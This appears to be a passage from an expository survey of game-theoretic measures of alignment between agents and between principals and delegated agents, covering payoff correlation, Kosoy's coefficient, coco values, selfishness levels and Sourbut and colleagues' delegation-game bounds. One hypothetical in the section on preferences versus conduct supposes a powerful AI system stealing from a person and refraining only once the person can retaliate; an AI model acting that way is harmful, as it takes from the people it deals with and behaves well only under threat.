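A common objection to this kind of measurement is that a language model's answers depend on superficial features of the question, so the fitted utilities may reflect those features as much as the model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing them, relabelling the options and placing them after long, unrelated programming work. The resulting utilities correlated highly with the original ones. However, the tests covered only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and a high correlation over many outcomes still allows outcomes of similar utility to switch order.

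A harder problem is that the order of the options can affect the choice. Even the strongest models in the study sometimes chose the same letter, "A" or "B", whichever outcome it stood for. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 preference, and the utility function then predicts held-out choices much better.

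That improvement supports averaging but not necessarily the explanation, because averaging would also help if the model had a weak preference hidden by its tendency to choose "A". In both cases, the two orders give opposite answers and the average is 50–50. Distinguishing the two cases would require a different kind of question, such as one that allows "no preference" or one that slightly improves one of the outcomes to see when the answer changes.

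A model's choices between two options may also fail to predict what it does when it can answer freely. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models gave that answer in just over 60 per cent of cases. This is far more than chance would produce with many options, but comparing two models' utilities would still leave a good part of their actual choices unexplained.

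## Alignment between two players in a game

One can compare two agents' reward functions even if the agents never interact. When they do interact, each agent's reward also depends on what the other does, so agents with partly opposed interests may help each other, and agents with similar interests may still do badly. Game theory studies such situations, and in 2021 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner asked how to measure alignment in them. The answers he received define alignment in different ways, and some later work extends them to agents that learn.

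### Payoff tables and Turner's question

The simplest model of a game is a payoff table. Two players, A and B, each choose a strategy at the same time, and each cell of the table lists what they receive for one pair of choices. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3/3 | 0/5 |
| A defects | 5/0 | 1/1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. But both players would prefer mutual cooperation to this outcome.

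In a common-payoff game, the two players' payoffs are the same in each cell. In a constant-sum game, they add up to the same total in every cell, so whatever one player gains the other loses. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows one side of a coin, and A wins 1 from B if the sides match and loses 1 to B if they don't.

Turner treated common-payoff games as having maximally aligned incentives and constant-sum games as having maximally unaligned ones. He asked how to assign every other game a number between these extremes, and what information beyond the payoff table one would need to compute it. No measure can separate the extremes completely, because a game in which both players receive 1 in every outcome is both common-payoff and constant-sum.

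### Payoff correlation

The obvious measure of alignment is the correlation between the two players' payoffs across the cells of the payoff matrix. As long as the payoffs vary, it is 1 in every common-payoff game and −1 in every constant-sum game. Like EPIC distance, it doesn't depend on the scale of each player's payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, A's payoffs are 3, 0, 5 and 1 and B's are 3, 5, 0 and 1, which gives a correlation of −0.69. The Pearson distance between them, which EPIC uses, is 0.92.

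Turner saw some merit in this measure but had three objections. One is that correlation gives both players the same number, although alignment can run in only one direction. Suppose A and B each choose 0 or 1. A receives the sum of the two numbers, and B receives their own number minus A's. Both players choose 1 out of self-interest. B's choice helps A, but A's choice harms B. The correlation between their payoffs is 0, which does not reflect this asymmetry.

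Correlation also doesn't account for how rationally the players choose, and it weights every cell equally, including cells that no sensible player would reach. Turner's example has 1/1 and 2/2 in the top row and −0.5/0.5 and 1/1 in the bottom row. A always does better in the top row and B in the right column, so rational players reach 2/2, the best outcome for both, but the correlation is 0.93 rather than 1. Changing the bottom-left cell to −10/10 lowers the correlation to −0.98. Rational players still reach 2/2, because A always does better in the top row and B, who can foresee this, chooses the right column.

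Weighting the cells by how often the players reach them would remove this problem but create another. In the prisoner's dilemma, the weighted correlation is about −0.92 if the players nearly always cooperate and each occasionally defects, but about −0.47 if they nearly always defect and each occasionally cooperates. The cooperative pair would therefore score as more opposed, because a lone defection from mutual cooperation moves the two payoffs in opposite directions by similar amounts.

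### Kosoy's coefficient

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed measuring how well B's choice serves A, compared with the best and the worst that B could have done. Let A's strategy be α and B's be β, where either may involve choosing at random, and let u(α, β) be A's expected payoff. B's alignment with A is then

[u(α, β) − min u(α, ·)] / [max u(α, ·) − min u(α, ·)],

where the minimum and maximum are over all of B's strategies while A's stays fixed.

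When both players defect, A receives 1 but would have received 5 if B had cooperated. B has made the worst possible choice for A, so the coefficient for B's alignment with A is 0. When both cooperate, A receives 3 but would have received 0 if B had defected, so the coefficient is 1. If B cooperates with probability p, the coefficient is p, whatever A does. The two players' coefficients can differ. When A cooperates and B defects, A's alignment with B is 1 and B's alignment with A is 0.

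B's own payoffs do not appear in the formula. Turner considered this a strength and accepted the proposal as a solution, at least for payoff tables. If we assume that B always chooses what is best for B, the coefficient describes B's incentives instead of a single choice. It is then 0 in constant-sum games and 1 in common-payoff games, wherever B's choice makes a difference to A. It is also 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, even though both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. This version of the coefficient therefore misses a shared interest that cannot exist in a constant-sum game.

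The coefficient is undefined when B's choice makes no difference to A. This happens at the equilibrium of matching pennies, where each player shows heads half the time and A's expected payoff is 0 whatever B does. Kosoy suggested letting B choose after seeing A's choice, in which case B always wins and the coefficient is 0. Turner suggested setting the coefficient to 1 when every cell of the payoff table is the same, since B then cannot act against A. Applying that convention to the equilibrium of matching pennies, however, would give full alignment in a constant-sum game.

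### A shared game and an opposed game

In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2013) split a two-player game into a cooperative component and a competitive one. If a cell of the payoff table gives a to player A and b to player B, both players receive (a + b)/2 in the cooperative component. In the competitive component, A receives (a − b)/2 and B receives (b − a)/2. Adding the two components restores the original table.

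| Outcome | Shared game, each player | Opposed game, A | Opposed game, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Only B defects | 2.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Only A defects | 2.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A player's cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, is the best payoff in the shared game plus the most that player can guarantee in the opposed game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best shared payoff is 3. The most each player can guarantee in the opposed game is 0, by defecting, so the coco value is 3 for each.

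The players' values differ when one has a stronger position. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), a shorter paper by the same researchers, gives an example with payoffs of 120/40 and 240/200 in the top row and 600/80 and 300/100 in the bottom row, with A's payoff first. The largest total is 680, or 340 each. In the opposed game, A can guarantee 100 by choosing the bottom row, so the value is 340 + 100 = 440 for A and 340 − 100 = 240 for B. The players can achieve this by choosing the 600/80 cell and having A pay B 160.

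The coco value is a recommended settlement, not a measure of alignment, but the split into shared and opposed games behind it is close to what Turner asked for. The opposed game is zero everywhere in a common-payoff game, and the shared game is constant in a constant-sum game. If both players' payoffs have the same variance, the payoff correlation is (V − W)/(V + W), where V and W are the variances of the shared and opposed payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, V is 0.56 and W is 3.13, which gives −0.69 again. All the variation in the opposed game comes from the two cells in which only one player defects. These cells make the correlation negative, but they do not lower either player's coco value, because neither player can force the other into them.

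The split requires a common unit for the two players' payoffs. Kalai and Kalai assume transferable utility, which means that the players can pay each other in something, such as money, that both value in proportion to its amount. If B's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are multiplied by 10, the best total is 50, when A cooperates and B defects. The coco value is then 29.5 for B and rises from 3 to 20.5 for A, although the rescaling does not change B's preferences between outcomes or gambles. The scale of a reward function is usually arbitrary, so the coco value depends on how one chooses to scale the rewards.

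### The cost of selfish play and the cure for it

Economists and computer scientists have long compared the outcomes of selfish play with the best possible outcome for the group. The price of anarchy is the largest total payoff in the game divided by the total at the worst Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 6/2 = 3. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. It is also 3 here, because the game has only one equilibrium.

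The price of anarchy measures how much total payoff players lose by acting selfishly, not how far their interests conflict. In a common-payoff game with 2/2 and 1/1 on the diagonal and 0/0 elsewhere, both players may get stuck at 1/1 because neither gains by moving alone. The price of anarchy is therefore at least 2, although their interests are identical. In a constant-sum game with an equilibrium and a positive total, it is 1 because every outcome has the same total. Adding a constant to the payoffs also changes the price of anarchy. Adding 10 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma lowers it from 3 to about 1.2.

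*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) measures how much players would have to care about the group for the best outcome to be stable. It adds α times the total payoff to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the largest total payoff is a pure Nash equilibrium. If no such α exists, the level is infinite.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who abandons mutual cooperation gains 2 and reduces the total payoff from 6 to 5. If players add α times the total payoff to their own, a player keeps cooperating only if α times this loss of 1 is at least as large as the personal gain of 2. The selfishness level is the smallest such α, which is 2. With α = 2, cooperating is worth 3 + 2 × 6 = 15 and defecting is worth 5 + 2 × 5 = 15. The total includes the player's own payoff, so that payoff has a weight of 3 and the other player's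 has a weight of 2. To keep cooperating, each player must therefore care about the other's payoff at least two-thirds as much as their own.

Apt and Schäfer prove that adding a constant to all payoffs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the selfishness level. They also prove that the selfishness level is unrelated to the price of stability: for any positive level and any price above 1, some game has both. This is possible because the level depends on the temptation to leave the best outcome, while the price depends on how bad the equilibrium is. If mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma paid each player 0.5 instead of 1, the prices of anarchy and stability would both double to 6, but the selfishness level would still be 2.

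The selfishness level and the price of anarchy can move in opposite directions. In the public goods game, n players decide how much to pay into a fund, and an authority multiplies the fund by c and divides it equally among them. The selfishness level is (1 − c/n)/(c − 1) for c between 1 and n, and the price of anarchy is c. With four players, raising c from 2 to 3 lowers the selfishness level from 0.5 to 0.125 and raises the price of anarchy from 2 to 3, because players become easier to motivate to contribute but the group loses more when they don't. Apt and Schäfer note that experimental economists have observed more free riding in larger groups and less when c is higher, as the selfishness level suggests.

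The selfishness level fails to answer Turner's question for constant-sum games, one of the extremes. Every outcome of a constant-sum game has the same total payoff, so every outcome is best for the group. Any such game with an equilibrium that needs no random choices therefore has a level of 0, the same as a common-payoff game. Matching pennies, which has no such equilibrium, has an infinite level.

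| Measure | Prisoner's dilemma | Common-payoff games | Constant-sum games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff correlation | −0.69 | 1 | −1 |
| Kosoy's coefficient, if B does what is best for B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coco value | 3 each | The best common payoff | Half the total, plus or minus what each player can guarantee |
| Price of anarchy | 3 | 1 or more | 1, if the total is positive |
| Selfishness level | 2 | 0 | 0 or infinite |

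### Preferences, or conduct given preferences

Much of the disagreement over Turner's question came from different ideas of what the number should describe. Turner wanted it to reflect what players do as well as what they want. His example was the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best if both hunt the stag, but each can hunt a hare alone. Suppose each hunter gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 1 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3. One partner might respond to a stag hunter by hunting the stag too. Another might hunt a hare, getting 3 instead of 4 and leaving the stag hunter with 0. The payoff table is the same in both cases, but Turner thought the first partner was more aligned than the second.

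One participant in the discussion replied that the question was ill-posed, because payoffs in game theory are utilities, and a utility is by definition what a player maximises. If the payoff table already includes everything the players care about, including each other, then no player can give up payoff to hurt someone. If it lists only material rewards, alignment depends on how each player turns those rewards into utility, which can't be read from the table. Turner answered that he wasn't assuming rational play. People have preferences that they don't know how to satisfy, and the Boltzmann-rational demonstrators in reward learning have preferences even though they make mistakes.

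This answer works for occasional errors but less well for the cases that distinguish Kosoy's coefficient. In a constant-sum game, B can score 1 only by getting its lowest possible payoff given A's strategy. Another participant objected that an agent that sometimes fails to get what it wants is different from one that does the opposite. If an agent always did the opposite, an observer would have little reason to attribute the original preferences to it.

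Another objection was that Kosoy's coefficient applies to an action, while people usually call agents or incentives "aligned". An AI system aligned with someone's values tends to act well for that person across many situations. The coefficient could describe this tendency only if the "game" covered everything the system ever does and its "strategy" were its whole program. A high coefficient would then just mean that the system's behaviour has high expected utility for the person, which restates the original goal.

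A further example shows why conduct alone can be a misleading measure of alignment. Suppose a powerful AI system can steal from a person, gaining 2 while the person loses 10. If the person tries to steal from the system, it retaliates and the person loses 100. The person therefore never steals, but the system does. Now suppose the person becomes equally powerful and can also steal, gaining 2 while the system loses 10. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, and under some theories of rational choice, two players who reason alike should cooperate. If both follow such a theory, neither steals. By a measure based on conduct, the system would have become aligned, even though its attitude to the person is the same as before and only the person's power has changed.

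These arguments favour separate measures of how well the players' interests agree and how well their actions serve each other. Correlation is a candidate for the first and Kosoy's coefficient for the second. Another proposal from the discussion connects the two by measuring how much a player would give up for the other's benefit. At mutual defection, B could give up 1 to raise A's payoff by 4. If B understands this and still defects, B gives A's payoff at most a quarter of the weight it gives its own. At mutual cooperation, B forgoes a gain of 2 that would lower A's payoff by 3, which suggests a weight of at least two-thirds if B has no other reason to cooperate. The person and the equally powerful system do have another reason, so their cooperation isn't evidence of such a weight.

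### Self-interest levels of learning agents

In most reinforcement learning environments, "cooperate" and "defect" are patterns of behaviour over thousands of steps rather than single moves, and nobody can write out the payoff table. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), Willis, Du and colleagues estimate a measure related to the selfishness level by training agents. They introduced this related measure for payoff tables in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023).

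The agents agree in advance to exchange part of their rewards. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward R and divides the rest equally among the others, so agent i ends up with

sRᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the other agents' rewards).

The self-interest level is the largest share that agents can keep while all of them still prefer to cooperate. At s = 1/n, each agent receives the group's average reward, so agents prefer to cooperate whenever cooperation raises the total. The level therefore lies between 1/n and 1.

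In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator gives a player 3 after the exchange and defecting gives 5s, so cooperating is better when s is below 0.6. Against a defector, cooperating gives 5(1 − s) and defecting gives 1, so cooperating is better when s is below 0.8. Both conditions hold only when s is below 0.6, so the self-interest level is 0.6. At that level, a player weights the other's reward two-thirds as much as their own, as at the selfishness level of 2.

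The two measures differ when a game has both a good and a bad equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the best outcome is already stable, so the selfishness level is 0. But if one player hunts a hare, the other prefers to hunt a hare too, unless s is below two-thirds. The self-interest level is two-thirds because it requires cooperation to be worthwhile whatever the other player does.

Willis and colleagues applied the method to three environments from Melting Pot, a collection of tests for groups of learning agents. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples, which regrow more slowly in a depleted patch and never regrow in an empty one. In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. In Externality Mushrooms, five agents choose among mushrooms that reward only the eater, only others, or both.

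The researchers began training with one agent and added the others one at a time, without any exchange of rewards. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four agents kept the apples growing, but with five or more the total collapsed because the agents picked the patches bare. The researchers then lowered s in steps and continued training from these selfish policies. This makes the test demanding, because the agents must abandon a selfish equilibrium rather than just avoid one.

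The table gives the average total reward around the point where behaviour changed, with the standard deviation over five training runs. The second column shows how much weight an agent gives its own reward relative to any one other agent's.

| Share kept, s | Own reward relative to another's | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3 | 295 ± 171 | 3,646 ± 416 |
| 0.29 | 2.5 | 540 ± 45 | 4,173 ± 374 |
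| 0.25 | 2 | 510 ± 48 | 4,613 ± 439 |
| 0.22 | 1.67 | 524 ± 30 | 4,289 ± 674 |

For each environment, the estimate is the largest s at which the total was not significantly below the best total. This puts the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. In Clean Up, agents that had cleaned the river only when the apples ran out changed their behaviour under the exchange. One became a full-time cleaner that picked no apples and lived on its share of the others' rewards.

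The difference between the two environments depends on the significance threshold. Willis and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1, and the p-value for Clean Up at s = 0.29 was 0.06. With the usual threshold of 0.05, the estimate for Clean Up would have been the same as for Commons Harvest. Levels are also hard to compare between groups of different sizes, because the lowest possible value is 1/n. At a level of 0.29, an agent in Commons Harvest can weigh its own reward 2.5 times as heavily as any single other agent's, while a player in the prisoner's dilemma, where the level is higher at 0.6, can weigh it only 1.5 times as heavily.

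In Externality Mushrooms, exchanging rewards slightly reduced the total reward. To find out why, the researchers mixed cooperative and selfish policies in every proportion and measured what each type of policy earned. The total was highest with one selfish agent, so the environment does not meet their definition of a social dilemma, in which every additional cooperator raises the total. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish agent gains in the long run by eating the kind that rewards everyone. The environment's design had appeared to put individual and collective benefit in conflict. Agents trained from the start in the full group acted selfishly, but only because they failed to discover a reward that arrived many steps later.

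The estimates depend on the learning algorithm and the starting point as well as the game. In a second test, Willis and colleagues started from agents that had only been trained alone. These agents learned to cooperate even with s slightly above the estimated range, although more slowly, and they did not cooperate without an exchange of rewards. The standard for full cooperation also depends on what the algorithm could find. In Commons Harvest, seven agents that shared all rewards equally still earned less in total than a single agent, and all seven would have earned more if six had done nothing. Because their interests were identical, the remaining loss came from poor coordination, which is a matter of capability rather than alignment.

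### Correlation where agents share an environment, and where they don't

Correlation can apply to learning agents as well as to payoff tables. *The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026) defines two agents' alignment as the correlation between their rewards over a stated distribution of states and actions. This distribution plays the same role as EPIC's coverage distribution.

Suppose one person wants a room at 18 degrees and another wants it at 24, and each person's reward is minus the square of the difference between the room's temperature and their ideal. Over whole-degree temperatures from 18 to 24, their rewards have a correlation of −0.85, because every change that helps one hurts the other. Over temperatures from 6 to 36, the correlation is 0.28, because both dislike a very cold or very hot room. Both correlations are correct, but only the first describes their dispute over the thermostat.

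With more than two agents, the correlation can't be −1 for every pair. If A is completely opposed to both B and C, then B and C must want the same thing. If n agents' rewards each have variance 1 and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their sum is n + n(n − 1)ρ. A variance can't be negative, so ρ must be at least −1/(n − 1), which is −1/3 for four agents. A correlation of −0.3 is therefore mild opposition between two agents, but close to the strongest opposition that four agents can all have towards one another.

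Farzulla also reports experiments from a companion study in which agents adjusted the amounts of several resources towards their own targets. The experiments varied the correlation between the agents' targets, not between their full reward functions. When all agents acted on the same resources, groups with more similar targets came closer to reaching them, partly because no single amount of a resource can satisfy agents with different targets.

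When each agent had its own private copy of the resources, the correlation no longer mattered to independent learners. This follows from the design, because one agent's target then doesn't affect what another can do or what it receives. The experiments detected no effect of correlation for agents trained on a team reward, but this isn't evidence that the effect is zero. When some resources were shared and others private, the estimated effect grew with the shared fraction.

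The experiments were exploratory, and Farzulla doesn't claim that they identify a single cause. A formula that combined alignment, the size of the stakes and the agents' lack of information predicted the outcomes less well than a model that estimated each effect separately. The case of private resources still shows a limit of any measure based only on preferences. Two agents in separate rooms can't help or harm each other, whether their rewards are identical or opposite.

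## Alignment between principals and agents in delegation games

When people delegate decisions to machines that interact with each other, agreement matters both between each machine and the person it acts for and among the machines. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study both kinds of agreement together in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In a delegation game, several people, called principals, each have one agent, and only the agents choose strategies. Every outcome gives a payoff to each agent and each principal. Sourbut and colleagues ask how much welfare, meaning average payoff, the principals lose when their agents play.

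### Two cars and two passengers

In the main example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, A, and a beachfront road, B. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers the cars' payoffs.

| First car / second car | Cars' payoffs | Cars' welfare | Passengers' payoffs | Passengers' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A / A | 3/3 | 3 | 2/3 | 2.5 |
| A / B | 6/2 | 4 | 3/3 | 3 |
| B / A | 2/6 | 4 | 4/6 | 5 |
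| B / B | 0/0 | 0 | 3/0 | 1.5 |

Each car gets more from A whatever the other does, so both take A. The cars' welfare is then 3, although 4 is possible. Their ideal welfare is 6, which would require each car to get its highest payoff at the same time. The passengers' welfare is 2.5, half what they would get if the first car took B.

The first car prefers the motorway and its passenger doesn't, which is a problem of control. The cars also congest the road when they could have taken different routes, which is a problem of cooperation. Sourbut and colleagues divide each problem into alignment (how similar the preferences are) and capability (how well the agents satisfy the preferences they have). The four resulting measures are individual alignment and individual capability for control, and collective alignment and collective capability for cooperation.

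They set five requirements for these measures:

- Any combination of values of the four measures should be possible.
- Individual alignment should be highest only for identical preferences and lowest only for opposite ones, and collective alignment should be highest only when all the players have identical preferences.
- Fully capable agents should achieve the highest possible welfare for themselves, and also for their principals if each agent is fully aligned with its principal.
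- If all players' preferences are identical, their best possible welfare should equal their ideal welfare.
- Rewriting the payoffs without changing anyone's preferences should not affect the individual measures, and rewriting them without changing the group's preferences should not affect the collective ones.

The second half of the third requirement turns out to need an extra condition.

### Individual alignment

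Sourbut and colleagues first standardise each player's utility function, so that positive affine transformations make no difference. They subtract a typical value c(u) and divide by the size of what remains, m = ‖u − c(u)‖. If v̂ and v are the standardised utilities of a principal and their agent, the individual alignment is

IA = 1 − ½‖v̂ − v‖.

In the experiments, c(u) is the mean payoff over all outcomes and the size is the L2 norm. The standardised utilities are then unit vectors whose dot product is the correlation ρ between the two players' payoffs. The squared distance between these vectors is 2 − 2ρ, so half the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is the Pearson distance that EPIC uses. Individual alignment is therefore one minus the Pearson distance, or about 0.29 for unrelated preferences (ρ = 0).

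To take an example that is not in the paper, suppose the first car's passenger values the roads the other way round, at 2 for A and 6 for B, with the same congestion penalties of 3 on A and 2 on B. The passenger's payoffs for the four outcomes, in the order of the table, are −1, 2, 6 and 4. Their correlation with the car's payoffs is −0.41, so the individual alignment is about 0.16. It is above 0 because congestion lowers the payoffs of both the car and the passenger. The same calculation gives 0.24 for the first passenger in the table and 0.90 for the second.

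These values depend on the norm. In their worked example, Sourbut and colleagues measure size by the largest absolute value, which simplifies the arithmetic, and get 0.33 and 0.83. That norm violates the second requirement because utilities of (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, −1) over three outcomes count as completely opposed, even though the second player is indifferent between the first two outcomes and the first player is not. With the L2 norm, only exact opposites get the lowest score.

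The values also depend on how much weight each outcome gets. Sourbut and colleagues considered counting only the outcomes that self-interested agents might reach, but those outcomes depend on how capable the agents are. To keep alignment separate from capability, they give every outcome some weight. A measure of preferences alone therefore has reason to include cells that no sensible player would reach, although Turner objected to payoff correlation for including them.

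### Collective alignment

Collective alignment compares each agent with an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's welfare. If agent i's utility is uᵢ, with typical value cᵢ, size mᵢ and standardised version vᵢ, the imaginary agent's utility is

μ = Σ(uᵢ − cᵢ) / Σmᵢ,

and collective alignment is one minus the average distance from it, weighted by size:

CA = 1 − Σ mᵢ‖μ − vᵢ‖ / Σmᵢ.

Both cars' utilities have a size of about 4.33 and lie 0.65 from μ, so the cars' collective alignment is about 0.35. The passengers' collective alignment is higher, at about 0.63. The passengers agree that the first car should take B and the second should take A, even though their cars would never choose this independently.

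If n agents' utilities have the same size and every pair has correlation ρ, the formula with the L2 norm simplifies to

CA = 1 − √((n − 1)(1 − ρ)/n).

For two agents, this measure is one minus the Pearson distance between them. It is 0 when ρ is −1/(n − 1), the most negative correlation that all pairs of n agents can have at once. For unrelated agents, it is 0.29 with two agents but only 0.05 with ten, so a low value in a large group may mean only that the agents' preferences are largely unrelated, rather than opposed.

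Unlike individual alignment, collective alignment depends on the scale of each agent's payoffs. Two agents with exactly opposite preferences have a collective alignment of 0 if their utilities are the same size. If one agent's payoffs are ten times as large, the value rises to 0.67, because the group's welfare is then nearly the same as that agent's interests. A fairly high value therefore doesn't rule out completely opposed preferences when one agent's payoffs are much larger than the other's.

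Collective alignment (CA) limits the gap between the ideal welfare and the best possible welfare, w★. The gap is at most (1 − CA) × KΣmᵢ/n, where the constant K depends on the norm and can be 1 for the L2 norm. In the car example, this limit is about 2.8 and the actual gap is 2.

### Individual and collective capability

An agent's individual capability is the share of its attainable payoff that it gets, given what the others do:

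IC = (payoff − lowest attainable payoff) / (highest attainable payoff − lowest attainable payoff).

Kosoy's coefficient uses the same ratio but computes it from the other player's payoff. An agent that always plays a best response has an individual capability of 1, whatever its preferences are.

Collective capability builds on the price of anarchy. Let w₀ be the agents' welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium, and let w_ε be the lowest welfare they can get if each plays only as well as its individual capability guarantees. The collective capability CC is the agents' welfare improvement over w_ε, divided by w★ − w₀. If both cars are individually capable and both take A, their collective capability is 0. If they take different roads, perhaps by communicating or following a convention, it is 1.

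Taken literally, the two definitions conflict in this example. When the cars split up, the one on B gets 2 but could get 3 by switching to A, so its individual capability is 0. The measures are consistent only if individual capability describes how an agent plays on its own. Sourbut and colleagues interpret it this way when they estimate the measures from data, and they assume separate observations of the agents acting alone and acting together.

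### The bound on the principals' loss

Their main theorem limits how far the principals' welfare can fall below its maximum. With a hat for quantities that belong to the principals,

principals' loss ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w★ − w₀)] + R.

The first term is the loss from misalignment between each principal and their agent. The derivation replaces each principal's standardised utility with the agent's, for both the principals' best outcome and the outcome that occurs. Each replacement introduces an error of at most K times the distance between the two utilities. Misalignment causes a larger loss for a principal with a large m̂, because the outcome matters more to them.

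The second term is the loss from lack of capability. The part w₀ − w_ε comes from individual mistakes, and the rest comes from failure to cooperate. The factor r converts the agents' welfare into the principals' units. It lies between the smallest and largest of the ratios rᵢ = m̂ᵢ/mᵢ, which compare the size of each principal's utility with the size of their agent's.

The remainder R accounts for differences among these ratios. Sourbut and colleagues call the agents perfectly calibrated if all the ratios are equal. The remainder is then zero for a suitable choice of r. It is also zero if the agents' collective alignment is 1, because they then have no conflicting interests to weigh against each other.

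In the car example, with K = 1 and r = 0.65, misalignment contributes about 3.0 to the bound, and lack of capability and miscalibration contribute 0.65 each, for a total of 4.3. The passengers actually lose 2.5 and could lose at most 3.5, so the bound gives no information here. It still shows which conditions together guarantee that the principals lose nothing.

Small individual mistakes can greatly reduce welfare when agents interact. Suppose that two agents get 1 each in the only equilibrium of a game, but only 0.009 each if both use a second strategy. If an agent that switches alone from this second outcome can get at most 0.01 and as little as 0, each agent is achieving 90 per cent of what it can, so its individual capability is 0.9. Their welfare is nevertheless more than 99 per cent lower than in the equilibrium. Sourbut and colleagues prove that such games exist for any level of irrationality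 above zero, although welfare in many other games is much less sensitive to mistakes.

### Why perfect agents can still choose badly

If every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and the agents are perfectly capable, individually and collectively, the principals are sure to get a Pareto-optimal outcome, but not necessarily the highest possible welfare. In a Pareto-optimal outcome, no principal could do better without another doing worse. If another outcome helped one principal and harmed none, it would do the same for their agents, because each agent has its principal's preferences. The agents' welfare would then be higher in that other outcome, so perfectly capable agents would not have ended up with the original one.

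Many outcomes can be Pareto-optimal, and the agents may give the principals' interests the wrong weights when choosing among them. Suppose the agents must choose between an outcome worth 4 to the first principal and 0 to the second, and one worth 0 to the first and 10 to the second. The second agent's payoffs equal its principal's, but the first agent's are five times its principal's. The agents therefore receive 20 and 0 from the first outcome, and 0 and 10 from the second, so they maximise their own welfare by choosing the first. The principals' average welfare is then 2 instead of 5. Individual alignment is still 1 for both pairs, because the measure ignores scale by design.

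If the ratios rᵢ are equal, this cannot happen, and perfectly aligned and capable agents maximise the principals' welfare. The third requirement needs equal ratios as an extra condition. The coco value has a similar difficulty, since it also changes when one player's payoffs are rescaled.

Sourbut and colleagues argue that giving a machine's payoffs a scale can be meaningful even though the machine has no obvious wellbeing to add to anyone else's, because the weights can describe how agents settle conflicts. By a known result in welfare economics, any Pareto-optimal outcome maximises welfare under some set of weights. Agents that reliably cooperate therefore behave as if they used particular weights, though not necessarily fair ones. These weights might come from their principals' instructions or from the rate at which the agents trade one good for another.

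### Near-perfect alignment and a near-total loss

Principals can still lose out when each agent is well aligned with its principal but the agents cannot cooperate with each other. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each principal almost 1 and mutual defection gives almost 0, perfectly aligned and individually capable agents defect, and their principals lose nearly all the value of mutual cooperation.

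Sourbut and colleagues construct a family of games, based on the Traveller's Dilemma, in which nearly all welfare is lost even as the agents' collective alignment approaches 1. In a common version of the dilemma, two travellers each claim a whole number from 2 to 100. If the claims match, both receive that amount. If they differ, the lower claimant receives the lower claim plus 2, and the higher claimant receives the lower claim minus 2.

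If both travellers claim 100, each gets 100. But a traveller who claims 99 instead gets 101. The other then does better by claiming 98, and so on until both claim 2, which is the only Nash equilibrium.

The travellers' payoffs never differ by more than 4, so their preferences are very similar, with a collective alignment of about 0.92. Yet in equilibrium their welfare falls short of the ideal by 97 per cent of the range between the worst and the ideal welfare. If the highest permitted claim is 1,000, collective alignment is 0.99 and the shortfall is 99.7 per cent.

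The distance between the travellers' utilities is small because it averages over all combinations of claims, and for most of these the lower claim varies far more than the bonus does. The equilibrium depends on the bonus, which makes it worthwhile to undercut the other traveller. Any measure that averages over all outcomes, including the payoff correlation (0.986 in the first version of the game), can miss this kind of incentive.

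### Simulations and estimates

Sourbut and colleagues checked their bounds in randomly generated games. They fixed three measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth from 0 to 1. At each step, they generated 25 games with about ten outcomes, found all the outcomes consistent with the agents' capabilities and averaged the principals' welfare over them. Welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment affected welfare more than capability did, which Sourbut and colleagues attribute to coordination being easy in such small games.

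These relationships also held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes and with other fixed values, but the bounds were looser in larger games and with lower fixed values. In another 100,000 simulated games, miscalibration (unequal ratios) could make principals lose welfare even though the agents were perfectly aligned with them and lost none themselves.

For the simulations, the researchers built games with the required alignment and selected outcomes that matched the required capability, without using learning agents. The results therefore show how tight the bounds are and how welfare varies in random games, but not how capable or well aligned real systems are.

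In a second experiment, the researchers tried to estimate the measures from limited observations of 100 random games with 10 to 10,000 outcomes. Alignment was much easier to estimate because each observation included the payoffs of all agents and principals, so an observer could compute alignment over a sample of outcomes and use it as an estimate for the whole game.

Estimating capability requires a comparison with outcomes that the agents could have reached but that an observer might never see. Sourbut and colleagues assume that payoffs are never negative and that the observer eventually sees every outcome that the agents' capabilities permit. The lowest observed welfare divided by the highest is then an upper limit on collective capability. If the cars always take A, this ratio is 1 even though their collective capability is 0, so the limit is valid but gives no information about how badly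 they cooperate.

The finding that alignment is easier to estimate depends on being able to observe the payoffs. Outside a simulation, the main difficulty is learning what a person or a trained agent prefers, and errors in estimating those preferences would carry over to the measures of alignment.

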